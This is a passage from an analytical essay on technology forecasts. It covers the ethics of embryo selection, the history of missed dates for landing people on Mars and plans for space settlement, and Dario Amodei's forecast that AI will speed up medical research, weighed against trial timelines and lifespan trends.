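Safety objections apply most strongly to editing and surgery, while objections to embryo selection are more often about fairness and the pressure on parents. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, notes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Supporters can answer that public funding would widen access, as it has for IVF in some countries. But governments are unlikely to pay for a gain of a few points that their medical advisers consider unproven, so the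 inequality will probably last as long as the benefits remain in doubt.

Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that the companies push parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. The objection is strong when children compete for a fixed number of university places, because if everyone gained five points, nobody's rank would change. In Shulman and Bostrom's view, intelligence also contributes to economic output and scientific progress, so it is more than a competitive advantage. Competitive pressure could speed up adoption even among parents who dislike embryo selection, as it has with private tutoring.

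The history of eugenics influences the law. In the early twentieth century, several governments forcibly sterilised people they considered mentally unfit. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that parents should select the child with the best prospects, but that the state should not coerce them. Critics doubt that the choice would remain free, because a duty to choose the best child makes it harder to explain why the state should leave the decision to parents.

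The American public seems more open to embryo selection than the medical societies are. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which 61% were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two hypothetical embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. They did not have to pay for or go through IVF, though, which in the United States typically costs more than $15,000 per cycle and involves many days of hormone injections and a procedure to collect the eggs.

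## Landing on Mars and settling space

Engineers have known in outline how to send people to Mars since about 1950. The goal rests on firmer science than an anti-ageing drug, because the laws of orbital motion are exact and robots have operated on the Martian surface since 1976. Even so, every past target date for a crewed landing has been missed.

### Seventy years of dates for Mars

| Plan | Sponsor | First people on Mars | What it assumed | Outcome |
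|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Mars Project, 1952 | None | 1980s, in a companion novel | Gliders could land in Martian air | Never funded |
| Space Task Group, 1969 | A panel advising President Nixon | 1980s | Budgets would stay near Apollo's peak | Nixon approved only the Space Shuttle |
| Space Exploration Initiative, 1989 | President George H. W. Bush | By 2019 | Congress would pay for thirty years | Congress refused most of the money |
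| Mars One, 2012 | A private Dutch venture | 2023 | Broadcasting rights would raise $6 billion | Bankrupt in 2019 |
| SpaceX, 2016 | Elon Musk | 2025 | A giant reusable rocket that refuels in orbit | Missed |

Wernher von Braun wrote *The Mars Project* after building the V-2 and before leading the design of the Apollo rocket. He calculated that ordinary chemical fuels could take 70 people to Mars in ten ships, after about 950 flights to carry the parts and fuel into orbit. His plan to land in gliders relied on astronomers' estimate that the air pressure on Mars was about 8% of the Earth's. In 1965 the Mariner 4 probe found that it was under 1%, far too thin to support them. Von Braun's arithmetic was sound, but exploratory engineering works only when its facts are right or its margins are wide enough to cover the error. He was more cautious about timing than his successors. In 1954 he told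 readers of the magazine *Collier's* that people would reach Mars, but not for a century or more.

By August 1969, weeks after the first Moon landing, von Braun was proposing a much earlier trip to Mars. Twelve people would leave in November 1981 in two ships with nuclear engines. That September, the Space Task Group, under Vice President Spiro Agnew, offered Nixon several timetables for Mars. But a Gallup poll that summer had found 53% of Americans against paying for a Mars landing and 39% in favour.

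President George H. W. Bush announced his Space Exploration Initiative in 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of Apollo 11, and the next year called for an American flag on Mars before the fiftieth anniversary in 2019. NASA planned a programme that would cost about $500 billion over several decades. In 1990 the engineers Robert Zubrin and David Baker proposed a much cheaper plan, Mars Direct, in which a ship sent ahead would use Martian air to make fuel for the trip home. Their plan weakened the case that Mars was unaffordable, but nobody has tried it, so their cost estimate remains untested.

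Mars One planned to send four people on a one-way trip using technology it said already existed. In 2014 researchers at MIT simulated its habitat and found that the crew would start to suffocate after about 68 days. The crops would produce too much oxygen, which is a fire risk. Venting the excess would also release nitrogen, and the air pressure would eventually fall too low. A machine that removed only the oxygen would solve this, but nobody had built one for use in space.

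### Why Apollo kept its date

In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked for a crewed Moon landing before the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. NASA's share of federal spending rose above 4% in 1966, compared with less than 0.5% today. Rivalry with the Soviet Union gave politicians a reason to spend that much, and the close deadline meant they did not have to do so for long. Apollo needed the support of five successive Congresses, while Bush's plan needed about fifteen. If, hypothetically, each new Congress had a 90% chance of renewing the funding, the chance of all five renewing it would be 59%, compared with 21% for all fifteen.

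The Moon is also an easier place to land. It has no air, so a lander needs only rockets. Mars has enough air that an arriving craft needs a heat shield, but too little for parachutes to stop anything heavy. The heaviest object landed there so far is the Perseverance rover, at about one ton, and a lander for people would probably weigh at least twenty tons. One way to slow a heavier craft is to fire its engines at supersonic speed. SpaceX's Falcon boosters do this high above the Earth, where the air is about as thin as on Mars, but nobody has tried it at Mars.

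No Apollo crew was away for more than 13 days, but a trip to Mars and back takes two years or more. The International Space Station recycles about 98% of its water, but its crews rely on spare parts from Earth. Scientific American points out that the fuel for the return trip would have to be shipped ahead or made on Mars from ice and carbon dioxide. An instrument on Perseverance tested part of that process between 2021 and 2023, making 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air. A large ship would need hundreds of tons.

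Apollo's engineers could also rehearse by flying four crewed missions in the nine months before the landing and fixing faults between them. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient trip only once every 26 months, so engineers who discover a fault on arrival must wait about two years to test a repair there.

### Musk's successive dates

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to get people to Mars, and does not depend on Congress for most of his money. His dates have slipped anyway:

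| When he gave the date | First uncrewed landing | First people |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2018, in a small capsule | 2025 |
| 2017 | 2022 | Launch in 2024 |
| 2020 | Launch in 2022 | 2026, or 2024 with luck |
| 2024–25 | Launch in 2026 | Launch in 2028 |
| December 2026 | 2031 or 2032 | No date |

Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reports a podcast interview in which Musk said he hopes to land an uncrewed Starship on Mars in five or six years. In 2017 his estimate was five years. The new estimate fits only one launch window, in early 2031. A ship that missed it would leave in 2033 and land late that year.

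According to The Planetary Society's *SpaceX CEO Elon Musk updates Mars colonization plans* (2017), Musk called the 2024 date "aspirational", and major SpaceX projects ran about two years late on average. A forecaster who added two years to each date would still have been wrong. That average came from smaller projects, while the Mars plan required a rocket larger than any before it and several other things that nobody had done.

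An aspirational date is more a target than a forecast. But Kelvey's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan* quotes Musk as "fairly confident" in 2017 that the ship would be ready to launch in about five years. The complete rocket, now called Starship, first lifted off in April 2023, about six months later than he forecast. It reached orbit almost nine years after the forecast. Musk predicted the first launch fairly well but badly underestimated the work that would follow it.

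### The Moon comes first

In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars. *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) quotes his reasoning that ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, so engineers can learn faster there. The argument is good, but The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* (2026) notes that it was just as good all the years he was calling for Mars. The change was in SpaceX's business, as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and Musk wanted to build satellites for AI computing, eventually in lunar factories. Zubrin, now the best-known advocate of settling Mars, called the plan a "huge mistake" because the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city.

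The American government had already put the Moon first. A White House order of December 2025 called for a crewed landing by 2028 and for work on a permanent outpost to begin by 2030. In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, part of NASA's programme to return there. The next mission, Artemis III, was originally going to land, but in February NASA made it a test in which astronauts will practise docking with commercial landers. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports that officials expect to launch it in mid-2027. Wall's *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (2026) reports that the mission will stay in Earth orbit and had no firm launch date in late October.

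NASA hopes to land people on the moon in 2028, on Artemis IV. It has paid both SpaceX and Blue Origin to develop landers, and will choose between them once tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). The landing was expected to be three years away when SpaceX won its $2.9 billion contract in 2021, and it is still about two years away.

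Starship itself has made progress. It reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026, after thirteen suborbital tests, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii* (2026). On the next flight, in November, the booster came down in the sea instead of returning to the launch tower as planned, but the ship released 26 satellites, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026). Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) reports that the tower's mechanical arms caught the ship after 22.5 hours, the first such catch.

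Starship uses most of its fuel to reach orbit, so it can't go on to the Moon or Mars until tankers refill it there. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) explains that spacecraft have transferred ordinary propellants to each other since 1978, but nobody has moved hundreds of tons of supercold methane and oxygen between two ships. By late August, SpaceX had moved a few tons of oxygen between tanks inside one ship but had not tried a transfer between two. Starship's two flights since then carried satellites instead.

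China plans to land people on the Moon by 2030, and its programme is largely separate from the American one. If the American programme had a 50% chance of landing people by the end of 2030 and the Chinese programme had a 40% chance, which are only rough judgements, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 70%, so a crewed Moon landing by then is a reasonable prediction. A date for Mars has much less support, since no government or company has a funded schedule for landing people there.

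### Visits, bases and settlements

| | Visit | Supplied base | Self-sustaining settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest example | Apollo landings | Antarctic stations | None |
| Food and spare parts | Travellers bring them | Ships deliver them | Residents make them |
| Children | None | None needed | Essential |
| Main obstacles | Landing, life support, money | Decades of steady funding | Biology, industry, a way to earn a living |

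Landing people on Mars would be little evidence that a settlement will follow, though people often treat the two as stages of one project. NASA's long-term idea for Mars resembled a research station in Antarctica, with crews that rotate home, whereas Musk wanted a million residents (The Planetary Society, *A million people in 40 to 100 years*, 2016). A space settlement is a community off Earth where people live permanently and raise children. A town could meet that definition while importing its medicines and computer chips, but Musk wants a city that would survive if ships from Earth stopped coming.

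Nobody knows how many people a self-sufficient settlement on Mars would need. Iceland is a rich country with nearly 400,000 inhabitants, breathable air and plenty of water, yet it imports its cars, most of its medicines and all its advanced chips. An estimate of a million people for Mars is therefore a guess, and it may be too low unless robots do much of the work.

### O'Neill's colonies

In September 1974 the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed building settlements in open space rather than on a planet. *The Colonization of Space*, his article in *Physics Today*, described pairs of large rotating cylinders with soil, houses and lakes inside and mirrors to bring in sunlight. He thought a first pair for 10,000 people could be ready by 1988, and cylinders 32 kilometres long, with room for millions, by 2008.

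Rotation presses people against the inside of the wall, which feels like weight. A cylinder of radius *r* imitates the Earth's gravity *g* if it turns once in:

2π√(*r*/*g*)

The largest cylinders O'Neill proposed had a radius of 3.2 kilometres, so they would simulate Earth's gravity by turning once in a little under two minutes. Smaller habitats would have to turn faster, which can make people dizzy.

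Almost all of the first colony's 500,000 tons of material would come from the Moon, and only about 10,000 tons from the Earth. Escaping the Moon's gravity takes about 1/22 as much energy as escaping the Earth's. O'Neill wanted to throw lunar soil into space with a mass driver, a long track of electromagnets. He and his colleagues demonstrated a short working model in 1977.

In the summer of 1975, NASA sponsored a ten-week study at Stanford University and the nearby Ames Research Center that examined the idea in more detail. The participants preferred a wheel about 1.8 kilometres across, again for 10,000 people. They found that it would need roughly ten million tons of lunar rock to block radiation, many times the mass of the habitat. They estimated that building it would take 22 years and cost about $190 billion in 1975 dollars. The settlers would repay this by building satellites to collect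 sunlight and beam the power to Earth.

The study's plan broke no known law of physics, but its timetable depended on a lunar mine, an orbiting factory, a market for power from space, and cheap flights on the Shuttle and rockets derived from it. Of these, only the Shuttle was under construction. Government interest in solar power satellites faded after 1980, and nobody has mined the Moon. According to The Space Review, the mass driver that Musk proposed in 2026 for launching AI satellites strongly resembles O'Neill's.

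### What it costs to reach orbit

In 1972 NASA expected a Shuttle flight to cost $10.5 million and carry about 29 tons. Its planners had considered as many as sixty flights a year, but the Shuttle never flew more than nine.

| Rocket | Forecast cost per kilogram | Actual cost or price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle (2010 dollars) | About $1,900 | About $16,000 for operations; about $54,000 including development |
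| Falcon Heavy | About $2,200, in 2011 | About $2,350, with every booster discarded |
| Falcon 9 | | About $4,000, with the booster recovered |
| Starship | $20 or less | No established price |

The usual comparison of NASA's $1,900 forecast with the actual cost of $54,000 is slightly unfair, because the forecast left out development costs. The forecast was still too low by a factor of eight when compared with operating costs alone. Most of the Shuttle's costs were fixed, such as the salaries of the thousands of people who prepared it, so flying rarely made each flight expensive.

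The error made O'Neill's plan unworkable. Lifting 10,000 tons would have taken about 340 Shuttle flights, which is under six years at sixty flights a year but 38 years at nine. Reaching low orbit alone would have cost about $160 billion in 2010 dollars instead of $19 billion.

SpaceX's record on price is much better. Falcon Heavy cost about what Musk had forecast in 2011, although it first flew in 2018, five years after its original date. The often-reported figure of $2,700 per kilogram for the Falcon 9 is too low, because it divides the price of a flight that recovers the booster by the larger load the rocket can carry only when SpaceX discards the booster. The Falcon 9's advertised price has also risen since 2016, from $62 million to around $70 million. SpaceX probably spends well below that on each flight, but it has faced little competition that would force it to pass on the savings.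 Launch prices therefore fell in one large step, which is a much weaker basis for forecasting than the steady yearly decline in the cost of solar panels.

Musk has suggested that a Starship flight could cost about $2 million, or $20 per kilogram for a load of 100 tons. One customer, the space station company Voyager, has disclosed a launch price of about $90 million. That would be $900 per kilogram for a full load, which would still be a large improvement. To reach $20, SpaceX would have to fly each ship many times with very little repair, as airlines do with planes, and it has not yet recovered both halves of the rocket from one flight.

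### The arithmetic of a million people

In 2016 Musk said that a self-sustaining city of a million people on Mars could take 40 to 100 years, and would need about 10,000 flights with 100 people on each, according to World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk wants to send a million people to Mars* (2016). On the fastest schedule:

1. Forty years is 480 months, which holds about 18 launch windows.
2. About 54,000 people must leave in each window, or 540 ships of 100.
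3. If each ship needs ten tanker flights, that makes about 5,900 launches every 26 months, or seven or eight a day.
4. If each settler also needs ten tons of cargo and a cargo ship carries 100 tons, another 5,400 ships must leave in each window. With their tankers, the total rises to about 83 launches a day.

SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets 165 times in 2025, slightly less than once every two days. The number of tankers is uncertain. Ten tons per settler may be too low, since the International Space Station has about 60 tons for each member of its usual crew. In SpaceX's *Making Life Multiplanetary* (2017), the transcript of a talk, Musk says that a self-sustaining base needs thousands of ships and "many launches per day".

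The calculation assumes that nobody dies or goes home. If a tenth of the residents died or left between launch windows, and no children were born, about 118,000 people would have to leave Earth in each window, more than double the original 54,000. Births would lower that number. Musk envisions 1,000 or more ships in each window, according to Scientific American. That fleet could carry the original 54,000 passengers, but under half of the ships would be left for cargo.

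To be reused, each ship would also need propellant for the journey home. If 540 ships returned in every window and each took on 1,000 tons, the settlers would have to make 540,000 tons of propellant every 26 months. Musk planned for early crews to find water and build the first propellant plant, powered by a large array of solar panels.

In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017), Musk estimated that traditional methods would cost $10 billion for each person who went to Mars. He wanted to cut this to about $200,000, the price of a typical American house. That is a 50,000-fold reduction, whereas the reduction from the Shuttle's operating cost to Falcon 9's price was about fourfold. A larger ship, reuse and fuel made on Mars would all help, and their effects multiply, but reaching $200,000 depends on all of them working at nearly their full potential.

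Some later plans were even faster. The Davidson Institute reports that in 2024 Musk spoke of an independent colony within two decades and of ten launches a day. In May 2025 he outlined plans to send 500 landers to Mars in 2033, each with 300 tons of cargo. The plan was to start with a few uncrewed ships in the 2026 launch window, but none was ready.

### Can people live and raise children there?

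Nobody has conceived or given birth in space. In 1979, Soviet scientists put male and female rats together on a satellite for nearly three weeks, and none of the females produced a litter. In the 1990s, rats that spent part of their pregnancy on the Shuttle gave birth after returning to Earth. Japanese researchers reported in 2023 that mouse embryos had developed for four days on the space station, and many looked normal. These experiments covered separate parts of reproduction, and all took place in near-weightlessness.

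Gravity on Mars is 38% of the Earth's, and on the Moon it is 17%. The only people who have lived in partial gravity are the Apollo astronauts who landed on the Moon, and they stayed for three days at most. In weightlessness, people lose 1% or more of the bone in their hips each month unless they exercise hard. Martian gravity might prevent most of this loss or hardly any. A centrifuge on the space station has kept adult mice at the Moon's level of gravity for about a month. Their muscles kept their size, but the muscle fibres did not stay entirely normal. Nobody has tested whether a child's bones, heart and balance would develop properly in partial gravity, and ethics committees would not allow anyone to try without years of evidence from animals.

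Radiation is easier to predict because the Curiosity rover has measured it. Six months of travel each way and 500 days on the surface would give a person about one sievert, well above NASA's career limit of 0.6. By the usual estimates, that would raise the lifetime risk of fatal cancer by around five percentage points. A volunteer might reasonably accept that for one trip. Someone who lived on the surface without shielding would receive about 0.23 sievert every year, nearly a hundred times the average from natural sources on Earth. A few metres of soil would block most of it, but settlers would have to spend most of their lives underneath.

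Settlers would also have to recycle nearly everything. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a glass enclosure of 1.3 hectares in Arizona, for two years. They grew most of their food, but soil microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. After 16 months the oxygen content of the air had fallen from 21% to about 14%, and the managers pumped in more. Chinese volunteers did better in 2017 and 2018, when two groups took turns living in a sealed laboratory in Beijing for a total of 370 days and recycled about 98% of its materials. This is encouraging for a base, but the laboratory relied on outside electricity and on equipment from ordinary factories, and a self-sustaining settlement would have to produce both itself.

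SpaceX's web page *Mars & Beyond* suggests that people could grow plants on Mars "just by compressing the atmosphere". Growing food there in pressurised greenhouses is probably possible, but much harder than this implies. Mars has plenty of the carbon dioxide that plants need, but its sunlight is less than half as strong as Earth's, and settlers would have to wash toxic salts called perchlorates out of the soil.

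### A reason to stay

The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk’s Mars plan involves giant reusable rockets, spaceships flying 100 people* (2016) noted that Musk had yet to work out where the money would come from. He now has a personal incentive. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026), SpaceX's board has granted him a billion shares, which he earns in full only if the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. The condition is easy to check, but it does not provide settlers with a way to earn a living.

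A Martian export would have to be valuable enough to cover the cost of shipping it to Earth, and nobody has found a material on Mars that is. Even if someone did, robots might mine it more cheaply than people, who need air. Zubrin argues that settlers would sell ideas instead, because a shortage of workers would lead them to invent labour-saving machines and license the patents on Earth. Labour shortages did encourage invention in nineteenth-century America, but Americans also had farmland, cheap transport and a large home market, and an inventor today could work on the same problems more easily on Earth.

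Antarctica is a sobering precedent for settling Mars. It has breathable air, normal gravity and plenty of water, and ships can reach it in days. Yet only about a thousand people spend the winter there, nearly all at government-funded stations. Argentina sent families to one base in the 1970s, and a few children were born there, but no self-supporting town followed. International treaties restrict mining, so economics may not be the only reason no such town exists.

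### The Weinersmiths and their critics

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, began researching *A City on Mars* (2023) as enthusiasts for space settlement but became sceptics. They argue that advocates have concentrated on rockets and neglected reproduction, ecology and law. A settlement too small to survive alone would be no refuge from a disaster on Earth, and an Earth damaged by climate change or nuclear war would still be far more habitable than Mars. They also worry about conflict, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory but is vague about who may use it, and the best sites on the Moon, near ice and almost constant sunlight, are few. They would rather spend decades on research and then, if the results are good enough, settle in large numbers.

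Supporters of settlement reply that a base is the best place to get those answers. They argue that nobody can measure the effects of years in Martian gravity without going there, and that governments may never go if they wait until every risk is known. This is a strong argument for a base with adult volunteers, but a much weaker one for a town with children, who cannot volunteer.

In *Space Settlement: An Easier Way* (2017), the engineer Al Globus and colleagues propose starting instead in low orbit above the equator, where the Earth's magnetic field blocks much of the radiation, and rotating the habitat to provide full gravity. If people can adapt to four turns a minute, the habitat needs a radius of only 56 metres, far smaller than O'Neill's designs. This design avoids the biggest biological doubt, and supplies from Earth would arrive within hours. The economic problem remains largely unsolved,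 though Globus hopes that space tourism would pay for the first habitats. The settlement would also depend on the Earth for most of its materials, so it would not be the independent refuge that Musk wants.

Before anyone settles on Mars, a rotating laboratory in orbit could keep mice at Martian gravity, which is 38% of the Earth's, and let them breed for several generations. Stillbirths or deformed bones would be a serious warning, though healthy offspring would not prove that human children would be safe. NASA and Japan once planned to attach a large centrifuge to the space station that could have held animals at a range of gravity levels. NASA cancelled the centrifuge in 2005 to save money, after Japanese engineers had built much of the module that would have housed it.

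## The forecast that AI will do a century of medical research in a decade

Nearly all the medical forecasts described so far assumed that human researchers would keep working at roughly their usual pace. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, dropped that assumption in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that "powerful AI" would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, in which case the results would come by about 2031 to 2036.

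| Area | Amodei's forecast | His qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Eradication depends on poverty and inequality |
| Cancer | Cases and deaths could both fall by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and gene editing may cure most existing patients | Diseases that affect cells throughout the body may take longest |
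| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Length of life | Doubled, to about 150 years | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the decade |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatments for most conditions | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure are harder |
| Mental ability | Better focus and mood, and probably better cognitive functions across the board | None, but he gives no amount |

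Amodei says that he used no rigorous method for this list and that it will almost certainly be wrong in the details. His company also stands to gain if people believe the list, and he admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they describe the benefits of AI.

### The virtual biologist

Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Many biologists think AI can analyse data but can't produce better data. Amodei replies that he means a "virtual biologist" that would do everything biologists do, including inventing new methods and running experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants.

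His argument for a tenfold speed-up goes like this:

1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. It is usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing or CRISPR.
2. What limits the number of these discoveries is mostly skill. The same few people often make several of them, and people could have made some of them years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
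3. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could work on them at the same time.
4. Powerful AI could therefore make them at least ten times as often, and the rest of medicine would mostly follow.

The CRISPR example is decent evidence that clever people overlook things, but Amodei chose it with hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s knew thousands of other odd facts about bacteria, and nobody knows how many of them would have led to a useful tool. The last step of the argument, from faster discovery to faster treatment, is weaker. Researchers first used CRISPR as a programmable editing tool in 2012, and an earlier discovery would not have removed the eleven years between that and regulators' approval of Casgevy.

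It is also hard to say when the forecast's ten years begin, because they start with the arrival of powerful AI and there is no agreed test for that. AI can already do some of the things on Amodei's list of what powerful AI can do, such as proving unsolved theorems. If the diseases are still here in 2036, a supporter could still say that the ten years had not yet begun. Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further off.

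### Hassabis and the Chan Zuckerberg goal

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that AI might help to cure all disease, perhaps within the next decade or so. He also said that AI might cut the time it takes to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. The claim about drug design is much more modest and could easily come true without the other, since a newly designed drug still has to go through trials.

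Hassabis also runs a drug company, Isomorphic Labs, whose target dates are easier to check. In January 2025 he hoped it would have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. A year later he expected the first trials by the end of 2026.

In September 2016, Priscilla Chan, a paediatrician, and her husband Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, pledged $3 billion over ten years towards the more distant goal of curing, preventing or managing all diseases by the end of the century. This is far easier than curing them all, because a lifelong treatment such as today's HIV drugs would count as managing a disease. Chan said that people would still fall ill, but much less often. In November 2025 Zuckerberg said that advances in AI might make the goal possible much sooner.

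### How much time faster research would save

Amodei accepts that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Cells and animals grow at their own speed, studies of people can take years, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Good data are often missing, and living things are so complicated that even a very intelligent system could not predict everything about them. He therefore doubts that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, although he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are consistent because he treats experiments as a fixed delay, after which any number of parallel projects could deliver results together.

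He is more optimistic about clinical trials than most people in medicine. He thinks they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. For a drug that works very well, he expects a total delay of about a year, allowing for a few attempts. His example is the COVID-19 vaccines, but the epidemic and years of earlier research helped speed those up.

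How much this matters depends on the share of the work that AI speeds up. If a fraction *p* of a project goes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole project goes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose that a new drug takes 12 years, with 40% of the time spent on research and 60% on human trials and approval. These figures are assumptions, and real projects vary widely. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times faster:

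| Change | Length of project | Speed-up | Years' worth of new drugs in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | None | 10 |
| Research ten times faster | 7.7 years | 1.6 times | 31 |
| Research takes no time at all | 7.2 years | 1.7 times | 35 |
| Research ten times faster, trials half as long | 4.1 years | 2.9 times | 63 |
| Research ten times faster, trials take one year | 1.5 years | 8.1 times | 87 |

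The last column allows for Amodei's point about parallel projects. Except in the first row, its figures are based on AI starting ten times as many projects as usual from the first day. Until those projects finish, new drugs come only from older projects, at the normal rate. If a project takes *D* years, ten years produce *D* + 10 × (10 − *D*) years' worth of drugs.

This favors Amodei's forecast more than the 1.6 figure alone does. Halving the length of trials would achieve his range of 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in ten years, but only if hospitals could run ten times as many trials, with ten times as many patients and doctors. Otherwise, most of the extra drugs would have to wait to be tested.

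Regulators eventually approve roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials. If AI raised that success rate to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, though no individual drug would arrive sooner. For a disease where companies try one drug after another, the expected number of attempts needed to find one that works would fall from ten to five. Combined with research ten times faster, this would cut the average wait by a factor of about 3.1. If companies tested ten drugs at once instead, the chance that at least one worked would rise from 65% to 89%.

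Amodei is right that a very effective drug needs a smaller trial, but the trial may not be much shorter. Alzheimer's disease starts to change the brain about 15 to 20 years before symptoms appear. To show that a drug taken that early prevents the disease, researchers would have to follow participants for many years or find an early measurement that reliably predicts who will become ill.

### Rentosertib, from computer to phase 3 trial

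These figures can be compared with the actual timetable for rentosertib, the drug for lung scarring. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. According to *AI Meets IPF*, the company arrived at a drug candidate in 13 months, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. *A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*, an unofficial website that tracks the drug, gives 18 months.

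Human trials began in November 2021. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that in a 12-week trial of 71 Chinese patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start. Patients on a placebo lost about 20 millilitres. The result was encouraging, but each of the four groups had fewer than 20 patients, so chance could explain much of the difference.

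In September 2026 the first patient received the drug in a phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) describes plans for a "surprisingly traditional" trial of 320 patients. The company expects to finish enrolling patients in November 2028, have results in December 2029 and receive approval in September 2030.

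Finding the drug candidate took 13 months, and human testing and approval will have taken almost nine years if all goes well. AI saved about one and a half to three years at the start, so the whole project, leaving out the laboratory tests between these two stages, would be at most 1.3 times faster than usual. The drug could also still fail, and a single drug can't show whether AI raises success rates.

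### Scientists now have more ideas than they can test

Something similar seems to be happening across science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. If they now do in 40 hours what used to take 47, they are working about 1.2 times faster. Their tools were far weaker than the powerful AI that Amodei describes, but this speedup is still far short of tenfold.

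In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), about 44% of the scientists surveyed said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and about 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its work. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

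Amodei's virtual biologist would need robots or people to carry out its experiments. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford University who builds AI research systems, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and the laboratories can be extremely expensive. Better robots may ease these limits, but someone has to build and pay for the laboratories first.

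Nevertheless, 98% of the scientists surveyed for *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the 250 respondents were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI. Their answers are therefore expectations, and nobody has yet measured the acceleration.

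### Is a lifespan of 150 "on trend"?

Amodei defends his forecast of a doubled human lifespan by extending a trend. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75 years, so he considers it "on trend" for a compressed twenty-first century to double it again to 150. In January 2025, he told an audience at Davos that such a doubling was "not at all crazy", according to Lifeboat Foundation.

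The past trend would not raise life expectancy to 150 within a century. Life expectancy has risen by a roughly steady number of years each decade, not by a steady percentage, so another gain of 35 years would take it from 75 to 110. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026) extends the twentieth-century pace of a quarter of a year annually and gets a global life expectancy of 91 by 2100, which would not pass 150 until the middle of the twenty-fourth century. At the pace that Vaupel and colleagues found in the longest-lived countries, almost 2.5 years a decade, adding 75 years to life expectancy would take about three centuries. Even if AI fitted a hundred years of ordinary progress into ten, American life expectancy would rise from 79 to only about 104.

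A bigger problem is that many of the past gains came from preventing early deaths, and rich countries have few such deaths left to prevent. Peter Attia MD, a doctor's website, lists sanitation and antibiotics among the measures that prevented them. An American who reaches 65 lives to about 85 on average, so if nobody died before 65, life expectancy would be about 85. The other 65 years would have to come from keeping old people alive longer.

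Progress among older people has been slower. Stanford News' *Lifespan is continuing to increase regardless of socioeconomic factors, Stanford researchers find* reports that the average age at death of people who live past 65 has been rising by about three years per generation. With 25-year generations, that is about 12 years per century.

A life expectancy of 150 would be about 70 years above today's. Over 70 years, an adult's risk of dying doubles almost nine times. If the risk kept rising with age as fast as it does now, death rates at every age would have to fall to about a four-hundredth of their present level. The alternative is to slow ageing itself, which no drug has yet done in people.

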